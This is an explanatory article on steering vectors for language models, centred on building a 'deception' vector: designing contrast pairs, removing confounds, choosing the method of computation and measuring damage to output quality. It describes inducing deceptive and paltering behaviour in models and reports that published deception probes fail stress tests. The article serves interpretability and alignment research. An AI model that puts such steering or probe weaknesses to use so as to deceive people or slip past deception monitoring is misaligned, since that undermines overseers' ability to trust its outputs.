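# Steering vectors for abstract concepts such as deception, and what they do to output quality

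## What a steering vector is

A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to the intermediate results of a language model's calculation, in order to change what the model writes. The prompt and the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay the same. With the vector added, the model may answer more warmly, refuse more requests or drift towards a chosen topic. Researchers usually compute the vector from texts that differ in one concept, such as "Love" and "Hate", or an honest answer and a deceptive one.

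Using a steering vector takes little compute because the model doesn't need retraining. The vector's strength can also be adjusted by degrees, unlike a word in a prompt, which is either present or absent. Steering requires access to the model's inner workings, so most published work uses models whose weights anyone can download.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current models are transformers, which pass tokens through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called its embedding, and then revises that list at each layer. The list for one token at one layer is an activation. GPT-2-XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers and uses 1,600 numbers per token;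 large models can use tens of thousands.

A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that the activation for "bank" can come to reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms each token's activation separately. Neither part overwrites what it received. Each computes an update and adds it:

activation after the layer = activation before the layer + attention update + MLP update

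This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

Steering works because each layer adds its output to a running sum, called the residual stream. By layer 20, a token's activation is its embedding plus the outputs of the earlier layers. A steering vector is one more term in that sum, and later layers process it along with the rest. Elhage and colleagues point out that information in the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it. A vector added at only one layer can therefore affect every later layer and, through attention, the tokens that follow.

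### The steering equation

The whole intervention fits on one line:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation the model computed, v is the steering vector, α, the coefficient, sets the strength, and h′ is the activation the model carries forward instead of h.

Suppose a model used only three numbers per token. At some layer, "Love" produces the activation (3, 1, 0) and "Hate" produces (1, 1, 2). Subtracting the second from the first gives v = (2, 0, −2). The subtraction is meant to remove whatever the two words share, such as being short English words with a capital letter. Here the middle number cancels because it is the same for both words. Now suppose a token in a user's prompt has the activation h = (1, 4, 2).

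- With α = 0.5, h′ = (1 + 1, 4 + 0, 2 − 1) = (2, 4, 1).
- With α = 3, h′ = (1 + 6, 4 + 0, 2 − 6) = (7, 4, −4).
- With α = −1, h′ = (1 − 2, 4 + 0, 2 + 2) = (−1, 4, 4), a push towards "Hate".

The same vector can also be used to read an activation without changing it. Multiplying the matching numbers of h and v and adding up the results gives a rough measure of how strongly the concept is present, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. In the example, this measure is −2 before steering, 2 with α = 0.5 and 22 with α = 3. At α = 3, the added vector is almost twice as long as the original activation, so the push towards "Love" outweighs everything else the model had computed about the prompt, including what sort of word should come next.

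### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers expect that adding a vector to a language model's activations can steer the model because of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with the Matterhorn. A network could represent the mountain with an activation that lies far along the directions for "tallness", "symmetry", "pyramid" and "peak".

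The hypothesis has two parts, which the researcher Chris Olah separates in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). "Composition as addition" means that a model represents several concepts together as the sum of their vectors. For example, in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older systems assigned to single words, king − man + woman is close to queen. "Intensity as scaling" means that a longer vector in the same direction represents more of the same concept. Steering relies on both parts, because adding the vector has to preserve the prompt's own meaning, and increasing α has to strengthen the added concept, such as love, rather than introduce a different one.

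Olah also distinguishes these two rules from the claim that every concept is a single line. A concept could span several dimensions and still add and scale correctly, in which case a single vector would capture only one variety of it. If a model represented deception this way, a vector computed from outright lies might capture lying but not misleading half-truths.

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) review a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the concepts a network uses are directions, and a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. Steering needs only the weak version, but under that version a direction for sentiment in one model is no evidence that deception has a direction in another. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim that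 a concept is represented linearly is well defined only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the concept. They add that the best-known mathematical results in favour of linear representations apply only to the last layer, whereas steering is usually done in earlier layers.

A direction can count as a steering vector even if it also affects other concepts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats disentanglement, where changing one concept leaves the others untouched, as an additional and stronger property. Disentanglement would require the directions for different concepts to be at right angles, which is rarely exactly true in practice. If two directions overlap, moving the activation along one also moves it along the other.

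The hypothesis is therefore a working assumption, and *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) acknowledges that nobody knows precisely why steering works. Barez and colleagues caution that successful steering is evidence that the direction influences the behaviour, but doesn't explain how the model produces that behaviour. Steering may have changed several things at once.

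### Where the method came from

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced the basic method. Earlier researchers had run a separate optimisation to find each steering vector. Turner and colleagues instead ran GPT-2-XL on two short prompts, recorded the activations at one layer and subtracted one set from the other. They then multiplied the difference by a coefficient and added it to the activations of a third prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

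They repeated the demonstrations on Llama-1-13B and GPT-J-6B, and ran larger tests of sentiment and toxicity on OPT and LLaMA-3-8B. LLaMA-3's continuations of negative film reviews turned positive 67% of the time with the vector and 42% without it. In GPT-2-XL, adding a "weddings" vector at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

Adding a steering vector has different effects from adding a word to the prompt. Turner and colleagues compared the vector with putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence, and measured the model's perplexity, a score for how badly it predicts a text. Both methods improved prediction of sentences about weddings by a similar amount. On unrelated sentences, the extra word raised perplexity by 13%, while the vector left it almost unchanged. In another test, they took the difference between the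 embeddings of "Anger" and "Calm", before any layer had processed them, and added it at layer 20. This had little or no effect on how angry the completions were, whereas the difference recorded at layer 20 had a clear effect. The layers in between had evidently contributed something that the embeddings lacked.

Within months, other groups published related methods, including representation engineering and contrastive activation addition. Representation engineering is a wider family of techniques for reading and changing activations, while contrastive activation addition averages the difference in activations over many pairs of texts. Researchers have since steered refusal, personality, factuality and expressions of uncertainty. They have also steered newer models. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) cites work that changed the choices of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic,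 by steering along directions for emotions.

### What makes a concept abstract

Weddings are an easy target partly because a program can recognise text about them from keywords, without understanding it. To separate documents about weddings from others, Turner and colleagues searched for nine words, including "bride", "groom" and "honeymoon".

Deception is abstract in the sense that it depends on what the speaker believes and intends, so no fixed list of words marks it. The sentence "The last train leaves at nine" is honest if the speaker believes it, even if the timetable has changed and the speaker is mistaken. The same sentence is a lie if the speaker knows that the train leaves at eight and wants the listener to miss it. True statements can deceive too, as when someone who has broken a vase remarks that the cat was on that shelf this morning. With a language model, someone must also establish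 what the model represents as true before calling any of its statements deceptive.

Abstraction alone doesn't seem to prevent steering. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) reports that, among 150 concepts tested on three small models, superficial ones such as emoji use or punctuation style were substantially harder to steer than more abstract ones. Steering counted as successful if the concept appeared in the text, so the results don't show whether the vector represented the concept itself or something that tends to accompany it. For deception, that might be a shifty tone or a villainous character.

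A model may represent deception as a direction. Lee and colleagues list it among the concepts that researchers have reported as linear in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. But their survey also describes a case in which researchers first tested for the wrong distinction. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the state of the board from the activations of a small transformer that had learned the game Othello. Probes that had to tell black stones from white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes that had to tell "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99%. The model did not represent the difference between black and white in a simple way, and the same could be true of the difference between honest and deceptive.

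Steering vectors may also work less well for rules than for topics. Turner and colleagues tried to build a vector that would make a model follow the word "goose" with a particular scream, but the model produced garbled text about hands and dying. One bad result on a weak model proves little, but deception is more like that rule than like a topic, because what a deceiver says has to change with what the deceiver believes.

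### Fluency, coherence and capability

A steered model can display the intended concept and still write badly. Three separate things can suffer.

Fluency is how grammatical and natural the text is, sentence by sentence. A model asked why councils salt icy roads might reply, "Salt make water to freeze at more low temperature, so ice it melts and car do not slide." The explanation is correct and coherent, but the English is broken.

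Coherence is whether an answer makes sense as a whole. A model might respond to the same question with "Salt lowers the freezing point of water. Lima is the capital of Peru. Seventeen sixes are 102." Each sentence is well formed and true, but together they don't answer the question.

Capability is how well the steered model does on tasks unrelated to the steered concept, and researchers usually measure it with benchmarks. Suppose a model that normally multiplies correctly is steered towards cheerfulness and then asked for seventeen times six. It replies, "Ten sixes are 60 and seven sixes are 52, so the answer is 112." The reply reads smoothly and its steps follow from each other, but it gets seven times six wrong.

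Early experiments already showed this kind of damage. In the film-review test, Turner and colleagues measured disfluency using a second model's perplexity. Steering LLaMA-3 from negative to positive raised disfluency from 6.1 to 15.2. It also reduced the similarity in meaning between prompt and continuation, the closest measure of coherence in their results, from 0.43 to 0.28. Steering the same model away from toxic language barely changed disfluency (6.3 to 6.7) or toxicity (0.114 to 0.108). With a wedding vector at a coefficient of 100, GPT-2-XL wrote "I don't know what i n the being of it" in a passage that was still recognisably about weddings.

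Their results on capability looked much better. The wedding vector made a negligible difference to GPT-2-XL's answers on ConceptNet, a set of nearly 30,000 general-knowledge sentences. But this test used a different model and vector from the film-review test, and they did not examine reasoning.

It is harder to judge a model's capability when steering it towards deception than when steering it towards weddings. If a model steered towards deception gives 112 as the answer to seventeen times six, we can't tell from the answer alone whether it has lost some of its arithmetic ability or is giving a false answer because the steering worked.

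## Writing the contrast pairs

To build a steering vector for deception, a researcher needs texts with deception and texts without it, because the deceptive texts alone are rarely enough. When Turner and colleagues added a vector made from "Love" alone to the prompt "I hate you because", GPT-2-XL still continued with insults. It produced an affectionate completion only when they also subtracted "Hate".

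The subtraction matters because most of an activation has nothing to do with the concept. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, treat each activation as a sum of three parts:

activation = concept + shared offset + everything else

The shared offset is a large vector common to every activation. "Everything else" covers the topic, grammar and other details of a particular text. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2-XL's activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, and checked which words each average pointed towards. All three pointed towards the same words, "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". After they subtracted the average activation over general text, the fantasy vector pointed towards "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports vector towards "victorious" and "cheering".

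Subtracting one text of a pair from the other leaves:

positive − negative = difference in the concept + difference in everything else

The offset cancels, along with anything else the two texts share. Some of the remaining differences vary from pair to pair. One honest answer may be about trains and the next about soup, and averaging over many pairs shrinks these differences. It doesn't shrink a difference that recurs in every pair. If each deceptive answer is longer than the honest answer in its pair, length is a confound, and the vector contains length as well as deception.

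Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, list the usual confounds as length, sentence structure, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing. Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, use the term "content pollution" for subject matter that ends up in a vector meant for style, and argue that subtraction removes content only if the paired texts match extremely closely. Published pairs often don't match that closely. For truthfulness, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a request for an accurate summary of an event with a request to make up plausible details about it. These are different tasks, so the vector may contain a shift from reporting to fiction.

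### Single words and minimal sentences

A pair such as "Love" and "Hate" takes seconds to write. The two words differ in sentiment but also in the phrases they usually appear in, and that second difference can't be averaged out with only one pair. Longer prompts may also differ in their number of tokens, so Turner and colleagues padded the shorter prompt with spaces.

Putting the words into a sentence gives more control. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses pairs such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", with 100 different subjects for each concept. Only the last word differs within a pair, so the subject and the grammar cancel. However, the vector may represent the word "happy" rather than the emotion.

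Wang, Cowley and colleagues avoid naming the target word by asking the model to guess it from clues. The clues "money, finance, teller, account" suggest "bank", and "money, finance, bonds, reserve" suggest "treasury". The shared clues cancel, leaving what distinguishes a bank from a treasury. GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words. Filters removed lists that gave the answer away, lists that differed in length by more than two tokens, and pairs that a probe could not tell apart using the model's activations. About 130 pairs remained. Abstract targets such as "ambiguity" and "luck" generally did worse than concrete ones on the probe check.

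A more basic weakness of short pairs for deception is that they mention the concept without requiring the model to deceive anyone. A vector made from "deceptive" minus "honest" might lead a model to write truthfully about liars. *Representation Engineering* (2023) similarly distinguishes concepts, which a model recognises in a text, from functions, which it carries out. It treats honesty as a function, so it prompts the model to behave honestly or dishonestly.

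### Persona templates

*Representation Engineering* uses a template for honesty that tells the model to pretend to be either "an honest person making statements about the world" or "a dishonest person". The same true statement follows both instructions, presented as the model's reply, so the reply's topic, length and wording cancel exactly. A direction computed from these pairs identified which instruction the model had received in more than 90% of new examples. Subtracting the direction from the activations also made a model that had correctly named Mount Everest say that the world's highest mountain is in the United States.

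The two texts still differ in their instructions. A chat model normally behaves much like an honest person but has to play a character to be a dishonest one, so the vector may partly represent role-play. Obedience is another confound because the reply is true in both texts, so the model told to be dishonest has disobeyed its instruction by the end of the sentence.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, reduced the obedience problem by ignoring the last five tokens of each reply. For a fact about the blue whale, they used the reply only up to about "The blue whale is the", before it became true or false. They then trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instructions, facts, layers and choice of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in how well the probes detected deception, while the choice of facts explained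 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, the wording explained 71.0%.

In tests by Natarajan and colleagues, the wording of the instructions sometimes made a large difference to a probe's score. On one set of questions where the model was under pressure to lie, a probe trained with the default honest and deceptive personas scored 0.374, where guessing scores 0.5. Instructions written specifically about lying under pressure raised the score to 0.697, although the researchers picked the best instructions for each dataset after seeing the results. They didn't test steering vectors, but a steering vector computed from the same texts would also depend on the wording, so two researchers who both report a "deception vector" may have quite different vectors. Natarajan and colleagues also cite earlier findings that probes of this kind flag fiction and role-play as deceptive, which is what one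 would expect if the direction partly represented role-play.

### Multiple-choice questions

For contrastive activation addition, which averages over many pairs, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made the pairs from questions with two possible answers. One question in their paper, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, tests whether a model accepts being modified by asking if it consents to a change that would make it use more slang. Option A is yes and option B is no. The researchers appended "A" to one copy of the question and "B" to the other, then recorded the activation at each letter.

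The two texts in a multiple-choice pair differ only in the answer letter, a single token, so they match more closely than in most other formats. But if the answer showing the behaviour were always A, the vector would push the model towards the letter A. Putting that answer under A in half the questions and under B in the other half cancels this effect. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted the activations, they always separated by letter. In good datasets, they also separated by behaviour, starting about a third of the way through the layers.

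Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show what can happen when labels and behaviour coincide. Their small Llama model had to judge whether one sentence followed from another or contradicted it, and it never answered "contradiction". They computed a vector from the difference between its successes and failures. The vector appeared to fix the problem completely when they applied it only to the contradiction questions. But it cut accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on questions the model had already answered correctly, because the model now answered "contradiction" where there was none. When the model succeeded at spotting a contradiction, it had almost always produced the word "contradiction", so the vector had captured the word. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the labels between the successes and failures, or swapping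 the labels.

Balancing the letters doesn't remove every other difference between the answers. In the slang question, the answer that accepts modification also starts with "Yes" and agrees with the user, so a dataset full of such questions would produce a vector that also represents agreeableness.

Choosing a letter is also a very limited form of deception, since the model doesn't have to compose a false statement. But when Panickssery and colleagues let the model continue after the letter, it usually justified the answer, even if it would normally have disagreed. The format remains popular for practical reasons. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that multiple-choice pairs are easier to generate symmetrically and make the effect of steering easier to measure.

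### Pairs generated from a trait description

Writing hundreds of pairs by hand is slow. In 2025 Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which need only the name and description of a trait. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) applies their recipe to 240 traits, in these steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4 receives the name of a trait and writes a one-sentence description, five pairs of opposed instructions and a scoring guide.
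2. The model under study answers 240 questions under these instructions. The questions range from ethics to everyday advice, so that no single subject dominates.
3. A judge model scores the answers, and the researchers discard refusals and answers that don't show the intended side of the trait.
4. They subtract the average activation over the remaining negative answers from the average over the positive ones.

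The questions have to give the trait a chance to appear. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) wrote the set of 240 questions used in *The Assistant Axis*, including one about how the model views people who take credit for others' work. A diplomatic character and an acerbic one would answer that differently, but might give the same answer if asked for the boiling point of water.

Other versions of the recipe use different filters. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses 20 questions and keeps an answer only if a judge gives it at least 50 out of 100 for both the trait and coherence. The coherence threshold is useful because garbled positive answers would put garbling into the vector. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) generates 5,000 answers per trait, then requires positive answers to score above 50 for the trait and negative ones below 50. Filtering can also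 leave too few answers, as it did for the trait "evil" in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, where the researchers had to use the unfiltered set.

Since the model writes both answers freely, they can differ in length, tone, vocabulary and even subject. Some instructions increase these differences. *Curveball Steering* (2026) has a model write a neutral answer in formal, plain language and a second answer that displays the trait as strongly as possible. Every trait vector built this way will also contain a shift from formal to expressive writing.

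Matching the two sides of each contrast pair more closely helps. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences per personality trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure. Researchers can also test a set of pairs before relying on it. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) accepts a set of prompts only if steering changes the intended behaviour, and changes it at least 1.5 times as much as any other behaviour measured.

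### Being told to lie

When the opposed instructions are "tell the truth" and "lie", the model's own answers raise the problem of obedience again. A researcher who labels each answer by its instruction has recorded what the model was told to do, which may not be what it did. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives a formula for how often the two agree, when half the examples carry each instruction:

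agreement = ½ × [(1 − rate of lying when told to be honest) + rate of lying when told to deceive]

Suppose a model lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 70% of the time when told to deceive. With equal numbers of each instruction, its behavior matches the instruction in ½ × (0.9 + 0.7) = 80% of examples, so labeling by instruction gets one label in five wrong. If the model always obeys, every label is right, but being told to lie and lying occur together in every example, so the data can't be used to separate them. Filtering out answers that ignored the instruction has the same result.

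Probes trained on this kind of data do pick up the wrong property. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes for truth, lying or deception. In one test they asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the formatting rule, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. Another test made the false answer more probable, and a third gave the model a character who privately believed something false. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests. But a failed probe doesn't prove that a steering vector built from the same texts would steer badly.

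### The mechanic and the salesman

A small exploratory experiment shows that a vector can end up far from its intended concept. A software engineer wanted a vector for paltering, which means misleading someone with technically true statements, in Gemma-2-2B, one of Google's small open models. One system prompt described an honest mechanic who states flaws clearly. The other described a car salesman who has to sell the car and palters to present its flaws as features. The data were five questions, each with a fact about a car, such as rusting paint or worn-out brakes.

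On questions about cars, raising the coefficient moved the answers from honest to partly spun to fully reframed, until they became incoherent. On other subjects, the vector made the model dramatic and pushy instead of making it palter, and at higher strengths the model produced theatrical nonsense. When asked to assess a clearly unqualified job candidate, it became incoherent instead of making a misleading case for hiring.

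Subtracting the vector had a more consistent effect. The model dropped its assigned character, including a nasty recruiter who mocked strong candidates, and reported the facts drily. The engineer concluded that the direction ran from plain reporting to subjective, rhetorical performance.

This result is unsurprising because a salesman differs from a mechanic in job, motive and manner of speaking as well as in honesty, and all five examples shared those differences. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues steered three much larger models away from their default assistant character, and strong steering often produced a mystical or theatrical style. Some of the salesman's theatricality may therefore also come from moving the model away from its default character, rather than from deception.

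The experiment is inconclusive because the engineer used five pairs and one small model, and judged the outputs by eye without computing any scores. A random vector of equal length didn't reproduce the pattern, but the engineer tried only one such vector.

### Revising a deception pair

The train timetable from the previous section can show how to remove confounds one at a time. Suppose the first draft has these two texts:

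- Told to tell the truth, the model answers, "The last train leaves at eight."
- Told to lie, it answers, "Relax, my friend! You've got hours yet, so why not stay for another drink?"

The true and false answers also differ in length, tone and topic. The first revision makes them identical except for one word, as in "The last train leaves at eight" and "The last train leaves at nine." A difference in tone can then no longer be confused with deception. The instructions still differ, so the vector may represent having been told to lie rather than deception itself.

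The second revision puts both answers after the same prompt. In the prompt, the model is a station clerk whose timetable shows the last train at eight, and a nearby hotel pays it for every traveller who gets stranded. Neither text now contains an instruction to lie. Von Klinski and colleagues made a similar change to their test data by placing true and false answers after the same character description, and many of the probes did especially badly on that data. In the clerk example, the lie still always names a later time than the truth, because a traveller told an earlier time would catch the train, so the vector may also encode lateness.

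The third revision uses the answer "The last train leaves at nine" in both texts and changes the timetable instead, which shows nine in the honest text and eight in the deceptive one. The texts now differ in what the clerk knows. They also differ in the number in the prompt, but other pairs can reverse that difference by giving the clerk a reason to name a time earlier than the true one.

Even with this version, the vector may represent error rather than deception, because a clerk who had misread the timetable would give the same false answer. Adding texts in which the clerk makes an innocent mistake would help with this. The honest answer is also easier to predict, because it repeats a number from the prompt. Prompts that make the false answer more probable would help reduce that difference.

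This much control also has a drawback, because the researcher writes the lie and the model might never have told it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) instead gives models an incentive to deceive and then sorts their answers.

### What to subtract

The examples so far mostly subtract an opposite, such as "Hate" from "Love" or a deceptive answer from an honest one. Subtracting "Hate" cancels much of what it shares with "Love", since both are strong feelings about someone, but it also makes the vector point away from hate as well as towards love. Many concepts, such as a fantasy story, have no obvious opposite.

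Jorgensen and colleagues instead subtract the average activation over general text. They compared the two approaches by having GPT-2 Small continue toxic comments. A vector made from a dataset of loving texts minus the general average produced less toxic and more positive continuations than "Love" minus "Hate". But the advantage may have come from the amount of text, since the first vector used a whole dataset and the second used two words. Their result with ordinary non-toxic comments, minus the same average, is more informative about the choice of texts. That vector reduced toxicity without making the continuations much more positive.

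Subtracting a general average cancels only what the target texts share with text in general, so any other peculiarity of the target texts remains. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured this on ten concepts with two datasets of equal size, one with a natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single group of topics. With the lopsided data, the steering score of vectors made by subtracting the overall average fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Their cosine similarity with the topic direction reached 0.849 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated), so they had largely become topic vectors. Removing the topic direction raised the score to 0.583.

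Choosing negative examples at random falls between these choices. For questions with a known answer, *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) pairs the correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong one, which keeps the question fixed and varies the error. *Representation Engineering* pairs the texts themselves at random. It reports that this often works well enough with its own extraction method, which uses the main axis along which the differences vary, but that pairs alike in everything except the concept can work better.

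For deception, unrelated text such as recipes would be a poor negative example. Subtracting its activations would leave everything that separates a conversation from a recipe, including the fact that someone is answering a question. A truthful answer to the same question cancels much more, and an innocent mistake also cancels the falsehood, because it is false as well.

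## Computing the vector and checking what it encodes

The researcher runs the model on every text in the contrast pairs, records the activations at one layer and combines them into a single vector. The vector depends on which tokens' activations the researcher uses and how the researcher combines them.

### Which tokens to read

A text of 50 tokens has 50 activations at each layer, and they hold different information. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) swapped activations to find which tokens carry information about whether a statement is true. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt ending "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced its activations, one token and one layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with "Chicago" changed to "Toronto", which makes the statement true. Swaps changed the model's answer when made at the city's name, at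 the end of the statement and its full stop, and at the end of the prompt.

Marks and Tegmark read the activations at the full stop because those at the statement's last word sometimes grouped by that word. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

Many steering studies take activations from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026), for instance, takes them from the end of an unfinished "Response:". Contrastive activation addition takes them from the answer letter. Other methods use the whole response. *Representation Engineering* does this for functions such as honesty, on the grounds that the model has to carry out the function while writing every token.

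In the station clerk example from the previous section, the last prompt token comes before the clerk names a time, so its activation can reflect an intention to lie but not the wording of the lie. The activation at the token "nine" reflects the lie itself, but also the fact that "nine" is a number. Averaging activations over the whole answer reduces the influence of any single word but includes the answer's tone and length. Researchers have to test which choice suits deception best.

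### Three ways to compute the vector

The mean difference is the average, over N pairs, of the positive activation minus the negative one:

v = (1/N) × Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. *Representation Engineering* applies it to the pair differences, after reversing the sign of every second one:

dᵢ = (−1)ⁱ × (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

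v = the direction of length 1 for which Σ (v · dᵢ)² is largest

The reversal is necessary because PCA normally begins by subtracting the average. If all the differences pointed the same way, that step would remove the direction the researcher is looking for. PCA also doesn't determine the vector's sign, so the vector may point towards honesty instead of deception. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, checks which group of texts scores higher along v and flips v if the negative group does.

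Logistic regression trains a probe to estimate the probability that an activation h comes from a positive text:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Training adjusts the weights w and the number b until p is close to 1 for positive texts and close to 0 for negative ones. The researcher then uses w as the steering vector. Its length depends on details of the training, so it usually needs rescaling.

### A small example where they disagree

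Suppose a model uses two numbers per token. A longer answer raises both numbers equally, and deception adds 2 to the first number. The ideal steering vector is therefore (2, 0). The researcher has four pairs, whose answers happen to differ in length:

| Pair | Honest | Deceptive | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| 2 | (1, 1) | (7, 5) | (6, 4) |
| 3 | (4, 4) | (2, 0) | (−2, −4) |
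| 4 | (5, 5) | (3, 1) | (−2, −4) |

The mean difference is (2, 0), which is exactly right, because the honest and deceptive answers have the same average length.

PCA gives about (0.75, 0.66). Within the pairs, length varies much more than deception does, so this vector mostly makes answers longer.

Logistic regression approaches the direction (1, −1). Subtracting the second number from the first cancels length and leaves 0 for every honest answer and 2 for every deceptive one, so this probe classifies every answer correctly. But adding (1, −1) to the honest activation (4, 4) gives (5, 3), which represents an answer that is shorter as well as deceptive. The mean difference steers perfectly, but as a detector it uses only the first number, and no cutoff on that number classifies more than six of the eight answers correctly.

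Marks and Tegmark used hypothetical data to illustrate the same weakness of logistic regression. The mean difference has an advantage here only because the two sets of answers have the same average length. If the deceptive answers were longer on average, the mean difference would include length, while logistic regression would still find (1, −1).

### Comparisons on real models

In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) compared the three methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours. The mean difference did best on all seven. On refusal, the model gave the intended answer an average probability of 88% with the mean difference, 79% with the probe's weights and 64% with PCA. PCA may have done poorly partly because Im and Li's formula doesn't alternate the signs.

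The results were less clear for open-ended questions, where GPT-4 scored the answers. The probe's weights had a larger effect than the mean difference on three of the seven behaviours. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), switching from negative to positive steering raised the score by 7.58 points with the probe's weights and 2.28 with the mean difference.

Im and Li also prove that adding the mean difference to the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. This result doesn't guarantee the best change in the text, and it doesn't cover activations that were already positive. On questions where the unsteered model already preferred the intended answer, the mean difference made that answer less likely for every behaviour, by 44 percentage points for corrigibility. The probe's weights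 made it slightly more likely.

The choice of method matters less when the two groups of activations are far apart. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared mean-difference and logistic-regression vectors on a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.99 on Llama and 0.98 on Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 on Llama but only 0.80 on Qwen, where the honest and dishonest activations overlapped more.

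### How many pairs

*Representation Engineering* reports that 5 to 128 texts are typically enough to compute a vector. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, tested this more closely on Llama 3 8B and 70B, using multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as honesty and power-seeking. They computed mean-difference vectors from increasing numbers of pairs, starting with one. The vectors stopped improving at around 80 to 100 pairs, and increasing the number from 160 to the full set of about 800 made almost no difference.

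Using too few pairs also made the models less capable. With a coefficient of 2, a vector from a single pair lowered the 8B model's score on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, by 30.7%, and the 70B model's by 60.0%. With 89 pairs, the 8B model scored 3.7% higher than without steering, while the 70B model still scored 8.4% lower. Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models are damaged less by steering. Their coherence scores support this, but the MMLU results suggest the opposite.

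Computing the vectors from more pairs did not help them work on new kinds of question. Hao and colleagues had another model write 540 questions resembling real user requests, and a judge model scored the steered answers for behaviour and coherence. Steering brought no clear benefit at any strength. The questions were synthetic and nobody checked the judge against human ratings, but the result suggests that a deception vector computed from multiple-choice questions may not work in conversation.

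They also measured how well the steered 8B model predicted its own unsteered answers. Even with a coefficient of 1, its predictions got worse on almost all topics, although any successful change in behaviour would cause some of that. An automated search also found prompts that reversed the steered answer, such as "upon further reflection and second thought, I reconsider!*", but such garbled prompts are unlikely to occur by chance.

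### Removing noise with sparse autoencoders

Another way to get a cleaner vector is to clean the activations first. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, many of which a person can interpret. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, used one with 131,072 features for Llama-3.1-8B, in these steps:

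1. Convert the activations of all positive and negative texts into features.
2. Keep the features whose average strength differs most between the two groups, and set the rest to zero. They tried keeping 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000.
3. Rebuild the activations from the remaining features.
4. Compute the mean difference or train the probe on the rebuilt activations.

They then tested steering on 50 prompts per concept and counted how many more produced the intended behaviour than without steering. At the best setting for each concept, denoising raised the mean difference's success rate from 16% to 26% for sycophancy and from 38% to 46% for coordinating with other AIs, but lowered it from 34% to 32% for refusal. The results for logistic regression were mixed, and its best success rate for coordination dropped from 24% to 12%.

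These gains are small. With 50 prompts, each prompt accounts for two percentage points, so even the largest improvement for the mean difference comes from five prompts. The best number of features also varied by concept. When Zhao and colleagues put the discarded features back and amplified them, success generally fell, which suggests that those features were unhelpful, although amplifying other irrelevant features might have had the same effect.

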